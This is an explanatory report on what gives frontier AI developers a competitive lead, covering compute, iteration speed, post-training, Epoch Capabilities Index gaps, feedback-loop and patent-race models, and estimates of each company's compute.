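# What gives a frontier AI developer its lead: compute, iteration speed and post-training, and what the race leaves for safety testing

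## What does it mean to lead in frontier AI?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of general capability. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn a question or an instruction into an answer, a picture or a series of actions. Training sets the weights. By the measure of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, three companies have held the record for the most capable released model since September 2024: OpenAI (maker of the GPT models behind ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). xAI (Grok) and Meta (Muse Spark) follow, along with the Chinese developers Moonshot (Kimi), Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek and Z.ai (GLM).

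The ranking of these companies matters to investors and customers. It also matters for safety, because a developer that spends an extra month checking a model for dangerous abilities gives its rivals that month to catch up.

### How a developer makes a model

Work on a new model starts with experiments. Researchers have many ideas for changes, such as a different mix of training data or a better way to grade answers. A full-size training run costs too much to risk on an untried idea, so they train small models with and without the change, compare the results and decide what to try next. Each round of this is called an iteration cycle.

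Pretraining is the first and longest stage of the full-size run. The model works through a very large body of text and at each point predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually follows more likely. After weeks or months, the developer has a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

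Post-training is everything that turns the base model into a useful assistant or agent. Developers train the model on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights towards the attempts that scored well. RL works most easily where a computer can check the answer, which makes mathematics and programming natural targets, as Epoch AI noted in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). In *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch post for its model of that name, OpenAI credited years of research and large bets on pretraining, RL and alignment (work to make a model behave as its developer intends). An outsider who sees only the finished model cannot easily tell how much each contributed.

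The developer then tests the model. Some tests measure how good it is. Others check for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon, and for dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving users. These checks are usually called pre-deployment testing when developers run them before a release.

Developers can release a model in stages and offer it to different users on different terms. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners on 30 September 2026 and to the public on 13 October, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter. Anthropic offers one underlying model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is open to all users and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must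 apply to use Mythos for security or biomedical research.

Inference means running the finished model after release to answer users or do work. Customers usually pay by the token. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2. A mode that generates tokens up to two and a half times as fast costs twice as much.

### Compute

All these stages use compute, the computing power of AI chips, which perform huge numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. Small experiments, pretraining and answering customers all rely on the same basic arithmetic, so the same chip can serve customers in the afternoon and run experiments overnight. But chips cannot always be switched between jobs, because a big pretraining run needs thousands of them on a very fast network, while chips scattered over several sites can handle ordinary customer requests. Reinforcement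 learning falls somewhere in between, because the model has to generate many attempts for a grader to score, and generating them is inference, just like answering customers.

Chips differ in power, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, each equal to the power of one Nvidia H100. For instance, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, Google-designed AI chips, at roughly 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, or 2 million H100-equivalents. Each TPU therefore counted as about two and a half H100s.

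At any given moment, a developer has limited compute and must divide it between serving customers, which brings in money now, and running experiments, which may lead to a better model some months later. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in that same quarter.

### From test scores to months

Models are usually compared by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed method of grading. A single benchmark is useful only for a limited time, because weak models fail nearly all of a hard one and strong models pass nearly all of an easy one, leaving their scores too close to compare. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) addresses this by combining many benchmarks into one scale, which is defined by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

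Merging tests of different difficulty takes some statistics. Epoch AI has described the method it used for a mathematics index with the same two anchors. The probability that model *i* answers question *j* correctly is

σ(*a*ⱼ(*θ*ᵢ − *b*ⱼ)),

where *θ*ᵢ is the model's ability, *b*ⱼ is the question's difficulty, and *a*ⱼ describes how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has an even chance of answering it; with *a*ⱼ = 1, a model two units above that level succeeds about 88% of the time. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded results. Two models that never took the same test can then share a scale, provided that other models link the tests they did take.

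Dividing a gap in ECI points by the yearly rate of progress gives the gap in years. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the 13 models that set a new ECI record between September 2024 and June 2026 and found a rise of 14 points a year. The line starts with the first reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The rate for earlier models was 6 points a year.

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, is a good example. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November gave it an ECI of 174, above the previous high of 169. The table compares the new score with those Mantell and Stewart listed in October.

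| Model | Developer | ECI | Points below Fable 5.2 | Gap in months at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 174 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 169 | 5 | 4.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 169 | 5 | 4.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 168 | 6 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google DeepMind | 166 | 8 | 6.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 166 | 8 | 6.9 |

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI's best released model was thus equal to a little over four months of progress. Fable 5.2 was also above the trend for the field as a whole. The trend line, extended to 12 November, was at 168, with a 90% prediction interval of 164 to 174, and Fable 5.2 scored 174. At the same slope, the line would not reach that score until April 2027.

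The four-month figure is uncertain. It depends on the pace of the field, and at the older rate of 6 points a year, the same five points would have been worth ten months. The scores are also estimates. Epoch AI put Claude Fable 5, the record-holder of June 2026, at 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. If both scores in November had errors of that size, and the errors were independent (a rough assumption), the true gap could have been from half a point to nine and a half points, or from two weeks to eight months. Scores also change after publication. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave Astra 166. That was three points lower than in the October newsletter, a difference equivalent to two and a half months, presumably because more benchmark results had come in.

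Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, including the ECI, but cautioned that those three lean heavily towards programming and mathematics. The fourth measure, based on a test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. That test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and allows no outside tools. Months of progress on the ECI therefore mainly reflect progress in programming and mathematics, and may not carry over to tasks that a computer cannot grade.

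### How large a lead is and how long it lasts

Anthropic lost its four-month lead in about a week. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, and on 17 November Epoch AI reported that it was roughly tied with Anthropic's Fable 5.2. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) places both models at the top of the index.

The four-month figure correctly measured the gap between two products on one day, converted into time at the whole field's average pace. Lead time, by contrast, is how long a rival needs to reach the leader's current level, and OpenAI needed at most eight days. No company builds a frontier model in eight days, so GPT-6.2 Astra must have been close to completion when Fable 5.2 appeared. The ECI covers only the models a company has already released, not those it is about to release.

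Individual companies progress in jumps, which a smooth trend line hides. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 157 in early September 2026, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October. That is nearly eight months of average progress in about six weeks, although part of the jump reflects a change of product line, since Flash models are Google's lighter and cheaper ones. Anyone judging Google's position in September by its newest model would have put the company much further behind than it was.

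### Released models, internal models and customers

An internal model is one that its developer uses but has not released. Developers can use a model for weeks or months before releasing it, and may never release some models, so a lead in released models can differ considerably from a lead in internal ones. In early November 2026, for example, a research system running on an unreleased Anthropic model proved a quantum-computing conjecture that had been open since 2008, as Linford (2026) reported in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*. Outsiders could see the proof, but they could not benchmark the model and place it on the ECI.

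Comparing released models makes developers that test for longer look further behind than they are. Suppose two companies finish equally good models on the same day, but one releases immediately and the other tests for two more months. The second will look two months behind on any public index. A developer's internal position matters more for who will build the next model first, because its researchers can use the unreleased model in their work, but outsiders have the least evidence about that position.

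Even among released models, the leader varies with the test. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra had set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the ECI but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 on the software engineering version. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, first on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology, but still judged it bad at software engineering. A high place on the ECI does not guarantee good results in practice either. Hong tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real work tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, say such mismatches arise partly because benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade and because developers sometimes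 train their models specifically for the benchmarks.

A lead in capability is also different from a lead in revenue or users. Customers care about price and speed, and they don't need the best model for much of their work. Kan and colleagues called Fable 5.2 "smart but expensive" and observed that many tasks already don't justify its cost. OpenAI sells to both kinds of demand. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the efficient one for everyday work. A company could earn the most money in the industry with a model like Sol while a rival held every capability record. The two leads still affect each other, since revenue pays for compute.

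### What might produce a lead

A developer can have the best models while trailing on some of the inputs used to build them. FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026*, a forecast from the time of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, ranked five American developers on the quality of their models and on four inputs: data, compute, talent, and the use of AI to automate research and development. Anthropic came first for models, talent and automation, and last for data and compute. Google came first for data and compute and had the best average rank. The forecaster nevertheless picked Anthropic to lead at the end of 2026, expecting the lead to depend on which company builds the best feedback loop, in which AI tools speed up research and the research yields better tools. These ranks are one forecaster's judgement, and some are based on anecdote.

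The forecast combines two claims, and the first could be true without the second. The first is about which inputs create a lead, specifically whether talent and automated research can make up for a shortage of chips or the company with the most compute wins in the end. The second is that a lead helps a developer extend it, because the best model is also the best tool for building the next one. If only the first claim is true, the top position will keep changing hands as companies hire, spend and build. If the second is also true, a gap of a few months could widen until no rival can close it, and the leader could keep its position through a much longer pause for safety testing than a developer whose lead lasts eight days.

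## Under what conditions does being ahead make a company pull further ahead?

A company can pull further ahead of its rivals just by working faster. Suppose each iteration cycle makes a developer's models 5% better on some measure. A company that completes four cycles a year improves by 22% (1.05⁴ ≈ 1.22), and one that completes six improves by 34% (1.05⁶ ≈ 1.34). If they start level, the faster company is 10% ahead after one year and 34% ahead after three. Because neither company speeds up, the ratio between their results grows by the same 10% every year. A compounding advantage is stronger because it raises the company's own rate of progress, so the ratio grows by a larger percentage each year.

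Each cycle may also yield less when cycles are shorter. A company that runs six cycles on the compute it used for four has a third less compute for each. Its experiments get smaller and their results noisier, so researchers more often keep a change that does nothing or drop one that would have helped at full size. Every cycle also takes time for setting up runs and checking results, and researchers may not come up with good ideas any faster. If the gain per cycle fell from 5% to 3.3%, six cycles would produce the same 22% a year as four. Cutting the cycle by a third therefore speeds up progress only if the gain per cycle falls by less than about a third.

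### A simple equation for the gap

Let G be the gap, in ECI points, between a leader and its closest rival. A simple equation for how it changes is

dG/dt = d + (a − s)G,

where dG/dt is the change in the gap in points per year. The constant d is a resource advantage, such as more chips or faster cycles, and adds the same number of points every year whatever the size of the lead. The coefficient a is the feedback from being ahead: with a = 0.5, every point of lead adds half a point a year to the gap. The coefficient s is the rate of catch-up: with s = 2, every point of lead takes two points a year off it. The equation is only an illustration. It comes from no published model, and nobody has measured a or s in these units.

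If s is larger than a, catch-up grows faster than feedback as the gap widens, and the gap settles at G = d/(s − a), where dG/dt is zero. If a is larger than s, each point of lead takes less time to gain than the one before, and the gap grows without limit. The table follows two companies that start tied, with d = 4 points a year and s = 2.

| Years after the tie | Gap with a = 0.5 | Gap with a = 2.5 |
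|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 13.7 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 27.9 |
| Long run | 2.7 | no limit |

With weak feedback, the leader stays ahead permanently, but its lead never exceeds 2.7 points, or a little over two months of progress at 14 points a year. With strong feedback, its lead grows to about one year of progress after two years and about two years of progress after three.

A developer can also lead with fewer resources than its rival, as Anthropic did in FutureSearch's ranking, in which case d is negative. If d = −4 and a exceeds s by 0.5, a gap of exactly 8 points stays constant. A leader that is more than 8 points ahead pulls further away despite its smaller budget, while one that is less than 8 points ahead eventually loses its lead. If s exceeds a, the company with fewer resources loses its lead, however large that lead was at the start.

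### What could feed a lead

Revenue is the most obvious source of feedback. A better model attracts customers, and their payments buy compute that helps build the next model. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calls this a flywheel, but one with a limit. In the first three months of 2026 Anthropic's revenue grew at a pace that would multiply it by 81 in a year, which Todd thought unsustainable partly because there was not enough compute to buy. Companies can also get money from sources other than revenue. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, observe that xAI reached the top three on a public leaderboard within 17 months of its founding, and take this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could still enter the market.

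More users also supply more conversations that can become training data, although Korinek and Vipra say such data is not the main source of improvement. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans's result that data can favour the company that is behind if the returns to more of it fall fast enough. A developer with a billion conversations may learn little from the next million, while a smaller rival still learns a lot. A leader also keeps revenue from users who don't bother to switch, but their habit doesn't improve its models.

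Success also attracts staff. Researchers like to work where they have strong colleagues and enough compute for ambitious projects, so a newcomer has to pay a premium to hire them away. But people who leave a leading company take their knowledge with them. The job market can therefore raise both a and s.

The fourth loop, in which a developer's best models help it build the next ones, is particular to AI. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop and argue that it could let the leading company pull further and further ahead, as long as progress does not get harder too fast. The loop works best while the leader keeps its strongest model to itself. Once rivals can buy the same model, they get part of the benefit, so Korinek and Vipra suggest giving outsiders quick access to the best tools as a remedy. Even then, the leader may be able to run more copies of the model. Epoch AI's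 *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) warns that AI-assisted research could widen the gap in capability between companies with a lot of compute and those with little, even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

Rivals catch up through spillover, which is knowledge gained from papers, staff moves or imitation, and through distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's outputs. These narrow a gap only if they help the company behind more than the company ahead. As Epoch AI puts it, if both sides benefit equally from a trick, a tenfold difference in compute remains tenfold. Copying also takes time, because even a rival that understood a new model's methods on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a training run, during which the leader would keep advancing.

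### Why faster work does not mean equally fast progress

AI speeds up some parts of research much more than others, and the slow parts hold back the whole. If AI does a share p of the work k times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the overall speed-up is

1/((1 − p) + p/k).

If AI can do half of a 100-day project eight times faster, those 50 days shrink to 6.25, but the other 50 remain. The project then takes 56.25 days, which is only 1.8 times faster. Even an infinitely fast AI could not make it more than 2 times faster. If AI could do 90% of the work eight times faster, the whole project would be 4.7 times faster. These figures follow from Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much a program gains from extra processors.

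The formula helps explain why estimates of how much AI helps researchers are larger than its effect on progress. Todd estimated in 2026 that making research staff 1.6 times as productive would make progress only about 1.2 times as fast, since experiments also need compute. That matches a share p of about 44%. At that share, making staff four times as productive would make progress only 1.5 times as fast. But the share can change. Todd notes that when AI makes programming easier, researchers may switch to projects that need a lot of it, and then gain more than the formula gives for their old projects.

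A speed-up can also be large without sustaining itself. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, compares two quantities. One, g, is how much a small improvement in AI raises the productivity of later AI research, after losses on the way, such as results that fail their checks. The other, σ, is how much harder research becomes with each improvement. Their ratio is

R = g/σ.

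If R is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger and larger ones in later cycles. If R is below 1, the effect fades, although AI may still speed up progress considerably. In the basic version of the model, more chips or researchers make everything faster without changing R, much as d in the gap equation can widen a gap without making it compound.

Cycle length matters more once R exceeds 1. Shorter cycles then make a company's advantage compound faster, whereas with weaker feedback they give it only a steady edge. In Burtsev's model, an advantage can grow by at most a factor of R in the time an improvement takes to feed back into better research. If R is 1.5, the advantage can grow at most 2.25-fold in a year with a six-month delay, and about 5-fold with a three-month delay.

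It is uncertain where real companies stand, and Burtsev picks the model's main parameters for illustration. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers what it calls a very rough calibration for Anthropic, in which the company would reach self-sustaining acceleration if moving from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by 15%. A fourfold boost to its staff, which the paper considers very likely an overestimate, would imply only 9% per ECI point, below the threshold. But the feedback is probably getting stronger, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. R could also fall again later. Burtsev shows that self-amplification stops if research within one approach keeps getting harder, until a new approach offers easier gains.

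Even self-sustaining acceleration need not widen the gap between companies. Burtsev simulated three competitors. In one case, little knowledge passed between them and the leader had stronger internal feedback than the others, so their paths slowly diverged. In another, each company's own R was below 1, but improvements spread so readily that the group's combined R was above 1. The open group took 2.8 years to get from one fixed level of capability to a much higher one, while the closed companies took 6.1 years. The exact times mean little, but sharing can speed up a whole field without letting any company pull ahead. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) argues that if every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead.

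### Experience as an advantage

Economists had looked at feedback from experience long before AI. In the 1950s Robert Solow and others treated technological progress as something that simply happened with time. Arrow (1962), in *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing*, made it depend on experience instead. The idea drew on a finding by the aeronautical engineer T. P. Wright, who reported in 1936 that the labour needed for the Nth aircraft body of a given type was

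b·N^(−1/3),

where b is the labour needed for the first one. Each doubling of N cuts the labour per aircraft by about 21%.

Suppose a leader has built 200 aircraft and its rival 100. The leader then needs 21% less labour than its rival to build the next one. If both build another 1,000, the leader's advantage shrinks to about 3%, because it has now built 1,200 aircraft to its rival's 1,100. Learning by doing preserves the leader's advantage if its lower costs win it enough extra orders to keep its experience at twice its rival's.

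Geanakoplos, in *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics*, stresses that Arrow thought learning comes from solving new problems, not from repeating old ones. If so, an AI developer should learn less from rerunning a familiar training recipe than from making a new one work. This favours the leader, which meets new problems first, but its rivals can learn from its solutions and skip some of its failed attempts.

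Experience can even hold a leader back. *The Bayesian Foundations of Learning by Doing* models someone who gets better at a technology by using it but loses part of that skill when moving to a better one, and loses more the bigger the jump. An expert may therefore choose never to switch, while a beginner, who has little skill to lose, keeps switching and eventually overtakes the expert. In AI, a new training method could give a smaller company a chance to overtake the leader if the leader's people, software and data suited the old method. The risk is smaller for a leader with the resources to try several methods at once.

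### Does the rival keep racing?

In the gap equation, both companies' efforts are fixed, but a company that has fallen behind can give up, and a leader with no serious rival can reduce its effort. Economists have studied these choices in models of patent races, in which companies pay for research and the first to make a discovery wins the patent.

In the simplest race modelled in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983), a company's chance of making the discovery at any moment depends on how long it has been doing research. The prize would pay for one company's research but not for two companies racing to the end. If one company started slightly earlier and both carried on, the early starter would be the first to reach the point where continuing is worthwhile even against a rival. It would then never quit, so the other would have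 to. Both companies can foresee this, so the late starter drops out at once, even if it is only a day behind and has almost the same chance of winning. The economists call this ε-preemption, because an arbitrarily small lead, ε, is enough to shut a rival out.

Competition can return if the company behind has a way to jump ahead, for example when research happens in stages. If the race requires a preliminary invention before the final one, the less experienced company may get lucky and finish that stage first. It then becomes the favourite, and the old leader may drop out.

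Hidden progress has a similar effect. In another version, each company sees its rival's work only after a delay. It can move one step, or sprint two steps at more than twice the cost. A company two steps behind gives up. A company one step behind sometimes sprints, hoping the leader has chosen the slower pace, and the leader sometimes sprints to guard against this. A bigger prize makes the follower willing to race from further out. But as the delay shrinks to zero, the follower loses the chance to surprise the leader, and ε-preemption returns.

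Frontier AI looks more like the races with leapfrogging. Developers build models in stages and can surprise rivals with a model they have kept internal, as OpenAI did when GPT-6.2 Astra matched Fable 5.2 within eight days. In its model of AI competition, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that rivals can observe a company's internal capabilities only after a lag. There is also no single prize today, since several developers sell models at the same time and second place still earns money. Whether that lasts depends on costs and sales. Korinek and Vipra point out that a market of a given size can support fewer developers as the cost of a frontier model rises, while a growing market can support more.

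*A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly* (Budd, Harris and Vickers, 1993) found that if both companies stay in the race, the gap between them tends to move in the direction that increases their combined payoff, meaning their profits minus the cost of their efforts. Suppose two equally good developers would cut their prices until each earned $1 billion a year, while a clear leader would earn $6 billion and its rival nothing. The leader then has $5 billion a year to lose if its rival catches up, but the rival has only $1 billion to gain, so the leader will spend more to stay ahead than the rival will spend to catch up.

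The gap would instead tend to shrink if the two developers earned most in total when both had strong models, which might happen if customers wanted several strong models for different tasks. Costs can also change the pattern. In some of the simulations by Budd and colleagues, they made the company behind work harder than the leader, even though every other effect favoured the leader.

A leader may pull away even when total profits and research budgets are fixed. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) models two companies that choose only which line of research to follow. If both follow the same line, they succeed or fail together and the gap stays the same. The company behind therefore has a reason to try a different line, even a slightly less promising one. It then has a better chance of catching up suddenly but makes less progress on average, so the expected gap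 grows. Cabral compares this to a two-boat sailing race in which the leading boat copies the other's course to keep it from gaining.

There are signs of this in AI. Epoch AI suggests that developers short of compute are more willing to try risky new algorithms, while those with the largest training runs tend to stay with proven methods. But Cabral's result holds only when the leader is already well ahead, the research lines are almost equally promising, and exactly two companies are competing. If one line is much better than the rest, both companies will choose it, and a leader with several rivals cannot copy all of them at once.

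*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) models competition between AI developers that invest in several abilities, such as coding and mathematics, to win head-to-head comparisons of their systems. In this model, gaps between developers close in the long run under two conditions. Further investment must eventually add almost nothing to an ability, and developers must keep improving in proportion to how far behind they are. The second condition is more likely to hold if a lagging developer can still improve with little investment and customers or evaluators reward the improvement.

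Leaderboard data fit the second condition. When a developer's gap in a category was 10 points larger, its next release tended to improve by 4.8 points more. That figure is not a value for s, because it is per release instead of per year and comes from users' votes, which the ECI does not measure. The theory also leaves out the feedback loop that matters most for a runaway lead, in which a better model speeds up a company's research. In the model of Raman and colleagues, a company's abilities depend on how much it has invested. Feedback from AI-assisted research could therefore overturn the result if it were strong enough to outweigh both diminishing returns and imitation.

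## How much of a lead comes from compute, and does reliable access matter as well as quantity?

Outsiders can measure compute better than any other input to frontier AI, because chips draw a known amount of power and somebody has to pay for them. There is strong evidence that more compute makes better models, but much weaker evidence that it decides which of the leading companies is ahead at a given moment, because those companies differ in compute by a factor of about two. By comparison, the best models of 2025 used thousands of times more compute than those of 2023.

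### Compute and technique in 809 models

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to separate the effect of compute from that of "secret sauce". Secret sauce is whatever lets one company get better models than others from the same compute, such as cleaner data or better engineering. The paper's dataset covers 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025, with each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects.

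They estimated each model's training compute as six arithmetic operations per weight per training token. Meta's Llama 2 70B, for example, has 70 billion weights and trained on 2 trillion tokens, which makes 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion, or about 8 × 10²³ operations. Then they fitted this equation to all the models at once:

ln(*y*/(1 − *y*)) = β₀ + β log₁₀*C* + δ + ν + ε.

Here *y* is the model's score as a fraction, corrected for lucky guesses, and *C* is its training compute. The term δ is the same for all models from one period and captures methods the whole field has learned. The term ν is the same for all models from one company and captures that company's own methods, or "secret sauce". The term ε is the remainder, which is specific to each model.

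The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score because extra compute raises a middling score much more than a nearly perfect one. The estimate for β was 0.79, so ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. That raises a score from 30% to 49%, or from 80% to 90%.

The same equation can convert differences in technique into equivalent amounts of compute. For the same compute, models from the last period had log-odds 0.69 higher than models from the first. Since 10^(0.69/0.79) is about 7.5, shared progress had the same effect as using about 7.5 times the compute. By the same method, DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient as small developers, and Microsoft was about 60 times as efficient.

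Mertens and colleagues measured how much each factor contributes to the differences among models using a Shapley decomposition, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result fairly. Suppose compute alone would explain 40% of the differences in scores, company alone 30%, and both together 50%. Counting compute first credits it with 40 points and company with the remaining 10. Counting company first credits it with 30 and compute with 20. Averaging over the two orders gives compute 30 points and company 20. With three factors, the method averages over six orders.

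Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the differences, while company and date together explained about 21%. The remaining 47% came from differences between individual models. Among the ten major developers, compute explained 45%. The share explained by company ranged from 14% to 34%, depending on which models the researchers included.

The study's best-known result, that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier, comes from a separate calculation. Mertens and colleagues added up the terms of the equation for the best model of each period and calculated compute's share. It was 77% for Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, and 88% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best of the last. They did the same for the smallest models able to score at least 15%. The table gives the change in log-odds from the earlier model to the later one.

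| Source of the change | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model above 15%: Flan UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Company technique | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total (rounded) | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, compute grew about 5,000-fold and the score rose from 30% to 85%. The added compute alone would have been enough to produce the whole rise. GPT-4.5 scored lower than its size, release date and developer predicted. Among small models, the gains came from technique. Nvidia's Minitron 4B scored slightly higher than Google's older Flan UL2 with about a fiftieth of the compute, and Nvidia's own technique and methods shared across the field contributed almost equally to that improvement.

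Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company is likely to stay dominant without better access to compute than its rivals. In their view, proprietary techniques mainly help a company make cheap models that are nearly as good as last year's best.

### How far the result reaches

The 80–90% figure applies to the gap between the best models of different periods. It doesn't carry over to rivals at a single date, because their compute is similar. According to the equation, a company with 1.5 times its rival's compute would score about 82% where the rival scored 80%. But even after allowing for their dates, models from the same company varied so much in efficiency that those at the 90th percentile got as much out of their compute as those at the 10th percentile would have got from 41 times as much. An unusually good or bad training run could therefore easily hide a moderate difference in compute.

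The study also provides little evidence about the techniques of the companies that matter most here. Its coefficients make OpenAI about 10 times as efficient as small developers and Anthropic about 9 times, but both estimates are very uncertain. For OpenAI, a rough 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 550 times. This is partly because the data include few models from these companies. The companies also don't publish how large their models are, so the compute figures for 16 models, including important closed ones, are an outside website's estimates. When the researchers excluded those models, compute was still the dominant factor, but the data then lacked many of the best models.

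The sample is also smaller than it looks. Most entries are variants of other models. On the public leaderboard that supplied most of the data, 211 base models account for 770 entries. The relationship may also be flatter at the top. Among the 61 larger models from major developers, ten times the compute raised the log-odds by only 0.47. If that slope held from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, compute would account for about two-thirds of the improvement, which is still the largest share but well below 88%. Errors in the compute estimates for closed models could cause some of this flattening.

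A bigger problem with applying the result to late 2026 is that the data end in March 2025 and leave out reasoning models. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten of these because they had no figures for the compute used in reasoning. With those models added back, scale explained less of the progress at the frontier but was still the largest factor. Soon after March 2025, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, whereas by Epoch AI's count each earlier whole-number generation of GPT had used around 100 times more than the one before.

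Newer data could help separate the effects of pretraining and post-training. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published how their pretraining loss had fallen over time. Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text, and *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. If two companies measured it on the same text, outsiders could see which had the better base model and attribute the rest of any gap to post-training.

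Finally, the study counts only the compute used to train each model, not the compute used in the experiments that led to the recipe. If a company spends a billion dollars on compute for experiments and finds a better data mix, the equation attributes the improvement to technique, even though finding it took compute. The same goes for distillation, since the equation omits the larger model's compute. Technique and compute are therefore less separate than the table suggests.

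### Who had the most compute

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total compute that each of five companies used for research, training and inference. It uses the name SpaceXAI for xAI, which is now part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX.

| Developer | Compute in December 2025, million H100-equivalents | 90% range | Relative to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 100% |
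| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 91% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 68% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 57% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 35% |

The three companies with the most compute are the same three that have held the ECI record since September 2024, as one would expect if competing for the record required a minimum amount of compute. But five companies are a small sample, and the range for Meta overlaps most of the range for Anthropic, so Meta may have had nearly as much compute as Anthropic and still trailed it in capability.

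The ranges are wide because the estimates are indirect. OpenAI has disclosed that its data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 a year earlier. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates the number of chips from this capacity, using the mix of chip models Nvidia had been selling and the power each one needs. A second estimate, based on OpenAI's cloud bill, gave 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the first.

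Anthropic has not published a figure for its computing capacity. The estimate starts from 1.4 gigawatts, a number in a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, and OpenAI had some reason to play down a rival. Cloud spending suggests a larger gap, since Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion in 2025, 42% of OpenAI's $16.3 billion. Epoch AI suggests that the spending gap may be larger because Anthropic added much of its capacity late in the year, or because it pays less per unit by using many Amazon and Google chips.

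Google DeepMind can use only part of Google's compute. Google owned around 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about a quarter of the world total, but about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. DeepMind has to share the rest with Google's other services, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

### Experiments, final runs and customers

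Only part of this compute is used to make new models. In 2025, OpenAI divided its compute about equally between inference and research, which includes both experiments and training models for release. The research share was higher in 2024. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research compute that year, which would be about three-quarters of its cloud bill.

Most of that $5 billion went on experiments. The final training runs of the models OpenAI released cost about $500 million, or a tenth. The rest paid for trial runs at different sizes, basic research and synthetic data (training material written by models). A company that knew the finished recipe could repeat the final run for a fraction of what the leader spent finding it, as Epoch AI notes, so part of the leader's spending also lowers costs for its followers.

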